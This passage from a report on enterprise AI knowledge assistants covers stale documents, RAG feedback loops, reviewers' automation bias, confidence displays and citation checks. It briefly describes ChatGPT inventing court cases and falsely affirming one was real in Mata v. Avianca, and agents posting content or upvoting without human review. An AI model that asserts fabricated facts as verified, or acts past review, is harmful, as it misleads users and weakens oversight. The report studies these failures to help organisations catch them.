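Giving expert answers priority can cause errors when the rules change. If HR had confirmed in 2025 that 10 days carry over, the saved answer could override the 2026 policy. *Optimizing and Evaluating Enterprise Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Packowski, Halilovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a sensible protection from a team at IBM. Before the software reuses a saved answer, it checks whether the documents behind that answer have changed. If they have, it treats the question as new.

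### Keeping one version current

In TechRadar's *The accountability gap behind one of AI's biggest risks*, the head of a content-software company argues that organisations make someone responsible for publishing a page but seldom for keeping it correct. He has a product to sell and offers no data, but this problem would explain how a 2024 leave policy stays in the store two years after anyone last read it.

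Review dates are the usual remedy for outdated content. Liverpool John Moores University's *Review and maintain your content* requires the owner of website content and a subject expert to agree on a review date. It recommends sending the reminder to a group, which presumably means the review still happens if one person leaves. The web team may unpublish pages that are out of date. According to Stack Overflow's *How to keep your knowledge base healthy with Content Health*, Stack Internal customers can choose the age, from 30 days to a year, at which content enters a review queue. They can also adjust the queue by how much people use the content. A rarely read page on reporting a data breach might then wait behind popular pages about expenses, even though an error in it could do far more harm.

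A rule can change before its next review date. If HR reviews the leave policy every January and changes it in June, the old text could stay in use for seven months. Approving a new policy should therefore include retiring the old one. The software can enforce this by giving both versions the same policy number and allowing only one to be marked "current". It can also search for other documents that quote the old policy, such as the managers' handbook, and send them to their owners.

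Xu and colleagues advise archiving old versions instead of deleting them, so that an organisation can undo mistaken updates. An auditor could also use the archive to see which text an old answer relied on. But the software must remove archived versions from the search index, or the assistant may keep retrieving them. Labelling them obsolete may not be enough. Stack Overflow's *Content Health* explains that marking a post obsolete adds a banner to the post and "[obsolete]" to its title, and that users add "obsolete:no" to a search to exclude such posts. An organisation that connects an assistant to such a site should test whether obsolete posts still reach the model.

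### What IBM learned from its failed questions

The log of questions the assistant failed to answer shows content owners which documents to write or repair first. An IBM team ran a system that answered customers' questions from software documentation. Users gave feedback less than 1% of the time, and staff reviewed answers themselves. For each question, they recorded whether the system should have been able to answer it, whether a document with the answer existed, whether the search found that document, and whether the reply was good. The team met for half an hour a week to fix the problems they found.

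In July, no document covered 40% of the questions the system should have been able to answer, and IBM recruited writers to produce the missing documents. The table gives the results as shares of all such questions.

| Result | July | December |
|---|---|---|
| A document contained the answer | 60% | 75% |
| The search also found the document | 42% | 40% |
| The user also got a helpful answer | 32% | 27% |

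Writers had added much of the missing documentation, but users got fewer helpful answers because the search missed 47% of existing documents in December, up from 30% in July. With only a single satisfaction score, the team would have seen the decline but not the reason for it. Because it had recorded each step separately, it could collect the failed searches and work on their causes.

The wording of a document can also cause failures. In a separate test with 189 questions about the Earth, one question asked for the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide in the air. The source sentence described cycles from 180 to 280 parts per million, and the model chose 180 when the right answer was 280. Adding a few words to the sentence fixed the error. With similar small edits elsewhere, the system answered all 189 questions correctly.

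That perfect score shows that the wording caused those errors, but not that the edits would help with other questions, because the team knew which questions it had to fix. A fairer test would use the edited text to answer new questions. Packowski and colleagues also asked writers on other teams to try the patterns that seemed to work, and turned them into guidelines. The guidelines recommend simplifying complex tables, explaining pictures in words, introducing each list with a clear sentence, avoiding steps nested within steps and adding a summary to long procedures.

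They also recommend collecting real questions before writing. A page might explain what login credentials are and why they matter, while users want to know where to find theirs. HR could apply this by adding "unused leave" and "carry over" to a policy that uses only the phrase "transferring annual holiday".

### Turning documents into questions and answers

Stack Internal offers a ready-made version of this correction loop, though the descriptions come from its vendor. In April 2026 Stack Overflow (2026) released Ingestion, a paid feature that uses AI to split an organisation's documents into question-and-answer pairs. The software scores each pair for accuracy and relevance and sends it to an expert. The company claims that teams can build a credible knowledge base "in days—not months" and that the result reduces hallucinations, but the announcement includes no measurements of either.

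According to Stack Overflow's *Ingestion Review User Guide* (2026), ordinary users can't see a pair until a reviewer publishes it. Each pair has the tag "ai-assisted", which the company advises reviewers to keep unless they have changed the text significantly. The quality score describes the AI's original text and doesn't change when a reviewer edits the pair. Reviewers can earn badges, and the site lists the most active reviewers. This recognition may help get pairs reviewed sooner, but it could also encourage reviewers to approve them too quickly.

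Short pairs can also lose context. A pair stating that 5 days carry over may omit the policy's sentence about other countries, and a reviewer who sees only the pair wouldn't notice. The pair will outlast the policy unless someone removes it. An administrator can delete all pairs from one source file, such as the 2024 policy, in a single step.

### When AI answers become sources

Suppose the assistant wrongly answers "10 days" and an employee pastes the reply into a team guide. The next search may find both the guide and the old 2024 policy, so the wrong answer appears to have two sources. Even if HR retires the policy, the error will remain in the store because the guide repeats it.

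Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated what happens when a model retrieves its own writing. The model answered a question from web pages, turned an answer into an article, and received that article among its sources in the next round. For a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, the first ten answers named different people. After five rounds of replacing one source at a time, all ten answers named the same people. One streamer who had appeared in half of the first answers now appeared in all ten, and another who had appeared often no longer appeared in any.

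In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations with models from three companies, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This happened only when the researchers added AI-written articles. However, the simulations included no new human writing, and in two of the three designs the model always received its own articles. In the third, a search selected from both those articles and the original pages.

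Druck and Smith left out factual questions because answers to those should agree. Their results therefore apply most directly to questions such as how to run a good customer interview, where a company could keep repeating one approach. For the leave question, it matters more that the models cited their own articles more often than other sources, even after the researchers allowed for differences in quality. If that holds for company policies, an AI-written guide could influence the reply more than the policy it misquotes.

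Stack Internal has some protection against this. Stack Overflow describes agents that draft a question and answer, show the draft to the user and post it only after approval, with the tag "ai-generated". It also says administrators can control or switch off what agents write. But in April 2026, its *MCP Server Quickstart Guide* described commands that draft content "for the user to review", while the August version describes the same commands as posting or publishing it. Only the wording may have changed, but customers should test what the commands do before giving agents access.

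Automatic votes are another risk. Stack Overflow advises people to check AI-assisted answers and upvote the ones they have confirmed, which makes those answers more visible. On the same page, it explains how customers can have an agent upvote any content it uses. If an agent upvotes the wrong guide each time it answers "10 days", the guide gains votes that look like human confirmation. An organisation should not let agents vote, and it should keep AI-written text out of the search index until a content owner has compared it with the policy.

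## Do people who check answers find the errors?

People who check AI answers find anywhere from almost none to almost nine in ten of the errors. An approver usually knows the subject but may have a long queue of drafts. An asker has only one answer to read and wants it to be right, but asked because they didn't know the answer. Approvers and askers therefore tend to miss errors for different reasons, although some habits affect both.

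### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that it causes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. An HR specialist makes the first kind of error by approving a draft that wrongly says "10 days" despite having read the 2026 leave policy, and the second by forgetting the country exception because the draft doesn't mention it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links the bias to people's preference for mental shortcuts and to the belief that a machine's judgment is better than their own. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

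Fluent wording may make the bias stronger. A colleague's confused email gives the reader a reason to doubt it, but a language model's wrong answers are usually as well written as its right ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises this concern. The concern is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, found no studies that tested it directly.

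Checking also takes time. Comparing "10 days" with the linked policy may take a few seconds, but finding out whether a later policy has replaced it may take ten minutes. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance (accepting wrong AI answers) when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If checking is nearly as much work as writing the answer, a busy person has little reason to do it.

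Hospitals have had this problem with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. At a large New York health system, 75 professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly every draft they sent and didn't consistently save time. These clinicians could ignore a draft and write their own reply, but an approver with a queue of drafts may find it quicker to accept one without reading it.

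### How well approvers do

Experts find most errors when they are asked to look for them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with 200 radiology reports that contained deliberate mistakes, such as omissions, misspellings and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the mistakes and less senior doctors found 80.0%. A reader can detect many such mistakes without consulting another document, so an answer based on an expired policy would probably be harder to catch.

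A smaller study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, is closer to an approver's normal work. Six emergency doctors edited AI-drafted discharge notes, and one of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the doctors removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. With only one such error, the study can't give a reliable detection rate.

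Experts can do far worse when judging a document as a whole. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The reviewers weren't checking AI answers, so automation bias can't explain the result. An organisation that asks approvers whether a draft "looks good" may get similar results.

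A 2025 experiment in Pakistan tested how wrong advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors, who had 20 hours of training in AI, each diagnosed up to six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The gap was probably wider on the three cases with wrong recommendations, since the averages also include the other three.

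However, the trial had no group that worked without AI. Even doctors who ignored the faulty advice would have scored lower than colleagues who received good advice, because they had less help. The trial therefore shows that wrong recommendations led to worse results than right ones, but not how often they caused doctors to get a diagnosis wrong that they would have got right without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the other experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being given suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

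| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers misjudged most of the mammograms. Mammograms are very different from written policies, but an approver who has just accepted ten good drafts is in a similar position when the eleventh contains an error.

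Other studies found smaller effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that suited their jobs. Many of the others paid members of the public to do unfamiliar tasks, and these participants had little reason to check carefully. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reported a randomised trial with pathologists in which the AI made 120 wrong predictions in 5,264 readings. Pathologists made a harm-relevant error by adopting a wrong prediction in only 12 readings. The AI in that trial read images, so its errors may have been easier for pathologists to notice than a wrong number in a fluent sentence would be.

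Experts seem least likely to be misled by AI when they already have their own answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in teams that made 1,440 decisions about AI answers. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards. When their first answer was correct, they switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time.

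That low figure leaves out the most worrying cases, in which the teams had no answer or no confidence in their answer. This happened on about half of the questions. The teams then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, although the AI was right in only 73.4% of these cases. Following a wrong answer in these cases doesn't count as overreliance in the study, because the team had no correct answer to give up. An approver who doesn't know the leave rule is in the same position as these teams, whatever their job title.

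People can also miss an error when an AI agrees with them. When one of the two AI systems gave the same wrong answer as a team and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. Similarly, an HR specialist who still remembers the old limit of 10 days could take the same number in the draft as confirmation, although both the memory and the draft come from the 2024 policy.

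### Lawyers who signed without checking

In some well-known failures, the approver didn't check the work at all. In the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT, a general-purpose tool, for legal research in 2023, and it invented several court decisions. When Schwartz asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

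In 2025, lawyers from two US firms filed a brief in *Lacey v. State Farm* in which about nine of the 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. One lawyer had produced an outline with Google Gemini and two specialist legal products. Lawyers at the other firm worked from the outline without knowing that it came from AI, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. The court's special master looked up the cases, found the errors, and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

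These lawyers had the expertise to find the errors, and looking up a case takes a minute or two. They seem to have relied on a colleague to do it. A company with several approvers could have the same problem if each assumes someone else has opened the source. Court cases can't show how common this is, since they include only the errors that someone eventually found.

### How well askers do

People who ask the questions also miss many errors. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on everyday recommendations, participants who had answered no clarifying questions named the planted fault in 38% of cases. When the researchers later described the fault, these participants said they had noticed it in 50% of cases. Some may have noticed it without mentioning it, while the description may have led others to believe wrongly that they had noticed it.

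People miss many errors even when everything they need to check an answer is on the screen. *HoT* (2025) asked 63 students to judge a language model's answers to maths problems and reading questions, with the relevant facts highlighted. They recognised 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones. They spent an average of 47 seconds on each answer, probably longer than most employees would spend on an answer about leave policy.

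People may also check less when they trust the tool. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their thinking and didn't measure whether they caught errors. It also can't show that trust caused the lack of scrutiny, because people may reasonably think less hard about tasks that the AI usually does well.

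*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. New employees, who depend most on an assistant, can therefore gain most from it when it is right and still be the most likely to be misled.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

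A reviewer can also change a right answer to a wrong one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

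People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

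Most of these experiments predate current language models and involved choosing from a fixed set of options. Results from newer trials with doctors are somewhat better. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. These doctors, in two groups, scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary resources. The model alone scored slightly higher than either group with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance.

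Approval, like escalation, should therefore go to someone who knows more about the subject than the assistant does. A help-desk worker who edits answers about tax could make them less accurate, even if the worker catches a few errors.

### When errors become rare

Improving the assistant makes its remaining errors harder to catch, because people are more likely to miss rare things. In a laboratory experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The task was visual, but reading hundreds of correct drafts in a row could have a similar effect.

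Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and finds 60% of the errors. The organisation then improves its documents and search until 10 answers are wrong, but the reviewer becomes less alert and finds only 40% of them. The costs in the table assume two minutes per answer and £72 an hour, as in the earlier examples.

| Result | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
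| Wrong answers in 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Errors found | 30 | 4 |
| Errors left | 20 | 6 |
| Answers read per error found | 33 | 250 |
| Cost per error found | £80 | £600 |

After the improvement, people asking questions receive 6 wrong answers instead of 20, but the reviewer now reads for more than eight hours to find one error. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 1% of the 990 correct answers, that adds about 10 wrong answers, more than the 4 the review removes.

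*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) expresses final accuracy as 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the share of AI answers that are wrong and q is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. If 5% of the AI's answers are wrong, a careful reviewer delivers answers that are 98% accurate, while one who approves everything unread delivers 95%. If the AI improves until only 1% are wrong, the figures are 99.4% and 99%, and a manager who looks only at final accuracy could hardly tell the two reviewers apart. The paper proves that if pay depends only on this accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers careful grows without limit as the AI improves. Planted errors can help because they show directly whether the reviewer is still checking.

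A growing workload can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, if more employees start using an assistant, it could give more wrong answers about leave even as its error rate falls.

### Do changes to the review process help?

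Reviewers who decide before they see the AI's answer have something to compare it with. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces overreliance, and the quiz teams worked this way. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

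Despite that result, the order may still matter when the AI is wrong. The study included no planted errors, and the AI was more accurate than the doctors, so following it usually helped. The researchers also noticed that when doctors pasted in their own diagnosis, it seemed to influence the AI's supposedly independent opinion. A knowledge assistant should therefore write and store its draft before the expert answers. Otherwise, the two may agree because the expert's answer influenced the draft.

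Deciding first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people had to decide first, wait before seeing the suggestion, or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. If approvers have to wait 30 seconds for every answer about leave, they will probably read their email instead of thinking about the question.

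Another option is to check only the claims that software has flagged. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which cue helped.

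Flags direct reviewers to claims that are more likely to be wrong, but they can miss most of the errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims that an AI verifier had accepted. They found errors in 3 of the 11 claims that a second AI judge disputed (27.3%) and in 2 of the 89 chosen at random (2.2%). These percentages are very uncertain because there were so few errors.

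The study estimates that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. If the randomly sampled claims are representative of those the second judge didn't dispute, disputed claims make up only about 4% of the total but contain about a third of the errors. An expert who read only the disputed claims would save nearly all the reading time but miss about two-thirds of the errors. As with the confidence signals described earlier, an accurate summary of an expired policy would probably not be flagged. An organisation that checks flagged claims should therefore also check a random sample of the others.

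Limiting how many answers a person reviews is sensible, though the evidence for a particular limit is weak. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes research on time pressure and automation bias as inconclusive, with results that may depend on the task. But a limit can give reviewers more time for each answer. If 3,000 drafts a month need two minutes each and the approver has 50 hours, each draft gets only one minute. Limiting review to 1,500 drafts would allow the full two minutes for each, but the organisation would have to decide openly what happens to the rest.

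### Review that misses errors can still pay

Review can be worth its cost even if it misses some errors. In the example with 50 errors, reading 1,000 answers costs £2,400. If each wrong answer would cost £400, finding 30 of them saves £12,000. After the improvement, finding four saves only £1,600, so reviewing every answer is worth the cost only if each error would cost more than £600. These sums don't include savings from later errors that review prevents when the approver tells the content owner which document was wrong.

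In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies also do harm because they give officials and the public a false sense of security, make it easier to adopt flawed software, and let agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

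False assurance can cancel out the benefit of review, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that askers would notice 3 of the errors themselves, leaving 7. The organisation adds an approver and labels each answer "Checked by HR", so the askers stop checking. If the approver finds 4 errors, 6 remain, and the organisation has spent 33 hours to reduce the total by one. If the approver finds only 2, 8 remain, one more than without an approver.

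Green's evidence mostly concerns tools such as risk scores for court decisions, where an official often can't look up the right answer. Someone approving answers about leave can open the current policy, so review should work better there than his argument implies. His concern about blame still applies. If HR approves 3,000 answers a month because management won't pay for someone to maintain the documents, the approver will take the blame for errors that management could have prevented.

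Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve its use. A company could adopt a similar rule for its assistant, requiring HR to remove expired policies and measure how many errors its approvers catch before anyone could cite their approval as a reason to release the system.

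## Do confidence signals and source links help people judge an answer?

Many interfaces show how confident the model is or link to its sources to help askers and approvers find errors. An employee who sees a low confidence score next to "10 days" might ask HR, and a link lets the employee read the policy. In experiments, however, these aids have changed people's opinion of an answer more often than they have improved their final judgement.

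### Confidence in an answer, a step or a word

A long answer can be right in one part and wrong in another, so a designer must choose between showing one score for the whole answer and showing several for its parts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these options in a study of 192 people in the US, none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Before deciding, people could open the links in the AI's answer or use a Google search panel.

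Four groups of 48 people saw the same answers with different displays of confidence. One group saw no confidence information. Another saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. The step-level group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The word-level group saw words shaded red if the model had given them a low probability, with darker red for lower probabilities. The table shows the results in per cent.

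| Confidence shown for | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4 | 82.7 | 51.7 | 65.7 |
| The whole answer | 65.7 | 76.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9 | 82.0 | 51.9 | 64.6 |
| Each word | 73.0 | 88.6 | 57.3 | 64.8 |

No display reliably improved accuracy. Word-level shading significantly increased agreement with the AI, by nearly six percentage points for both right and wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the shading reassured people, which seems plausible because a reader may take every unshaded word as confirmed.

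The gains and losses cancelled out because half of the AI's answers were wrong. Suppose the same shifts occurred with a workplace assistant that gave 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Employees would accept about 53 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. Overall accuracy would rise, but more employees would act on a mistake. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with an unnecessary check.

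The step-level diagram, by contrast, left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. People with the diagram searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no confidence information. They also clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%. Twelve people with the diagram did no outside checking, compared with five of those who saw a single score and four of those who saw shaded words. Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram as a check in itself.

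The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It also reports that people with the diagram clicked links on 11.8% of questions when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, and these figures can't average 31.8%. The figures for web searches don't have this problem.

Less checking didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, perhaps because checking helped little on such hard questions. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. The single score and the diagram made people less sure of their own answers. Average self-confidence on a five-point scale was 4.25 without a display, 4.09 with the single score and 3.96 with the diagram. Some doubt was justified, because people got about a third of the questions wrong, but it didn't help them identify which ones.

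The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also differed in appearance and scoring method. Each level of detail needs its own scoring method. The researchers left the scores uncorrected for overconfidence because they wanted to test what current models produce. With 48 people in each group, the study could have missed a small gain in accuracy, and it compared so many outcomes that an isolated significant result could be due to chance.

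### What people think the score means

A model can also express doubt in words. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this with medical questions. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the model wrote "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. This change is easy to make, but the software still has to identify which answers warrant doubt.

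Readers tend to trust an answer too much when it contains no sign of doubt. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence after reading them, and found that people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. Wording that matched the model's confidence brought people's confidence closer to it. A paragraph of background on holiday rules could therefore make an answer of "10 days" more convincing without adding any evidence for it.

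People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more precise than words. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. An employee who thinks "85%" means an answer about leave has already been checked has little reason to open the leave policy.

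The researchers, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a medicine. Some answers were right and others wrong. Most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage or a sentence with source icons. The researchers set this sign independently of whether the answer was right.

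People rated the answer's accuracy on a five-point scale. Among those who saw a confidence sign, ratings averaged 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low confidence. The averages were the same for right and wrong answers, at 3.77 and 3.62 respectively. The sign contained no information about the answer, yet it affected ratings as much as correctness did. The effect was small, but a high confidence score on an answer based on an expired policy would push employees toward believing it.

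The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if it was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Across all answers, trust fell more on average among people who had seen a high-confidence sign (0.57 points) than among those who had seen a low-confidence sign (0.41). Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards showing low confidence. That may protect the system's reputation after a mistake, but if an assistant shows low confidence on most of its good answers, employees will probably learn to ignore the warning.

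Most interviewees preferred confidence percentages to labels, but people in the experiment trusted answers with percentages less than answers with labels. Neither result shows which format better helps people trust right answers more than wrong ones. The experiment recorded opinions of a single screenshot, not decisions that depended on the answer.

### Telling people what to check

A score gives a reader a reason to doubt an answer but not necessarily a way to resolve the doubt. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested software that marks and ranks doubtful words and connections in a long text. When the reader selects one, the software explains how it might be wrong and suggests a way to check it.

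Eighteen people each reviewed two AI-written texts, such as a biography or an account of a historical event, before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They could make up to five checks on each text. They used U-Lens for one text, and for the other they saw a label on each sentence indicating low, medium or high support.

| Result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
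| Checks spent on text that contained no error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct verdicts after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

With U-Lens, nearly all five checks landed on a real error, compared with about three with the sentence labels. The sentence labels used the same underlying score that U-Lens used for doubtful words and passages, so much of the difference probably comes from U-Lens's more useful presentation. U-Lens clearly helped people find where to look, but it may not have helped them judge what they found, because the improvement in verdicts could be due to chance. The study had no group who read the text without marks.

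Six participants worried that following the marks broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. An approver reading the leave answer might check the marked phrases and skip an unmarked "10 days".

### Does the cited passage support the claim?

A source link can protect against an error only if the cited passage supports the claim and the reader can find the passage and checks it. In the pilot at Bloomberg, 55 employees in roles such as support, legal and operations asked about 4,000 questions of an assistant that cited its sources, over the course of a month. Kabra and colleagues found that the assistant sometimes invented links. It also linked to real documents that didn't contain the cited text. Even when it cited the right document, users could struggle to find the relevant text in a long page.

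The team then built EvidenT, which checks the evidence before the model writes the answer. After the search, the model copies relevant passages word for word and records where each came from. Ordinary software divides each passage into overlapping runs of five words and looks for those runs in the cited document. If more than 70% match, the passage stays. If only some match, the software keeps the matching part. If none match, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents, and either corrects the link or drops the passage. The model then writes its answer from the remaining passages.

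Suppose the 2024 policy contains the sentence "Employees may carry over up to 10 days of unused leave to the next year". Its 15 words make 11 runs of five consecutive words. If the model copied the sentence but wrote "5" instead of "10", five runs would contain the wrong number, and only six of the 11 (55%) would match. The software would cut out the part with the error.

The same mistake could survive in a longer passage. A 40-word passage has 36 five-word runs, and one wrong number affects at most five of them. At least 86% would still match, so the software would keep the whole passage, including the error. The team's measure of unsupported text uses the same 70% limit, so it wouldn't detect the error either. An organisation whose answers depend on single figures should therefore also check that every number in a copied passage appears at the same point in the source.

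Kabra and colleagues tested EvidenT on about 500 questions from the pilot, using a smaller and a larger version of the open model Llama. They compared EvidenT with two prompts that asked the model to cite its sources. The table shows the percentage of answers, with the smaller model's result first.

| Method | Cited a document that experts had chosen | Contained a link outside the search results |
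|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for citations | 52 / 73 | 31 / 18 |
| Prompt asking for one after every sentence | 47 / 71 | 54 / 23 |
| EvidenT | 77 / 93 | 0 / 0 |

Asking for a citation after every sentence made invented links more common, perhaps because the model had to supply a link even when it had no suitable source. EvidenT avoided invented links by using software to check each passage against the retrieved documents. It also corrected many wrong links. The smaller model had attached the wrong document to 24% of its passages and the larger one to 13.5%. The extra processing added about two seconds to a ten-second response.

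The test counted an answer as a success if it cited at least one document that experts considered sufficient for the question, even if the answer was wrong. Like other checks against the source, EvidenT would not catch the expired leave policy.

More than 200 employees then used the system over five months. Its share of thumbs-up ratings was 28% higher, in relative terms, than the original assistant's. Kabra and colleagues warn that other changes to the system or its users could have contributed. As with Caddy, these ratings measure satisfaction rather than accuracy.

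### Can the reader find the passage?

An employee who follows a link to the top of a 60-page handbook still has to search for the relevant passage. In EvidenT, clicking a citation takes the employee to the highlighted supporting text, so checking whether the policy contains "10 days" takes seconds rather than minutes.

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed similarly asked for short extracts from the source, and they preferred panels that opened inside the conversation over pop-up windows. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier study of fact-checking in which this kind of built-in display increased people's use of the evidence.

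A short extract, like a question-and-answer pair, can lose context, for example by leaving out the policy's sentence about other countries. The extract should include any conditions and exceptions that affect the claim, along with the document's title and date. If the software can't select these reliably, it could show the whole section and highlight the sentence that supports the answer.

### Does the reader look?

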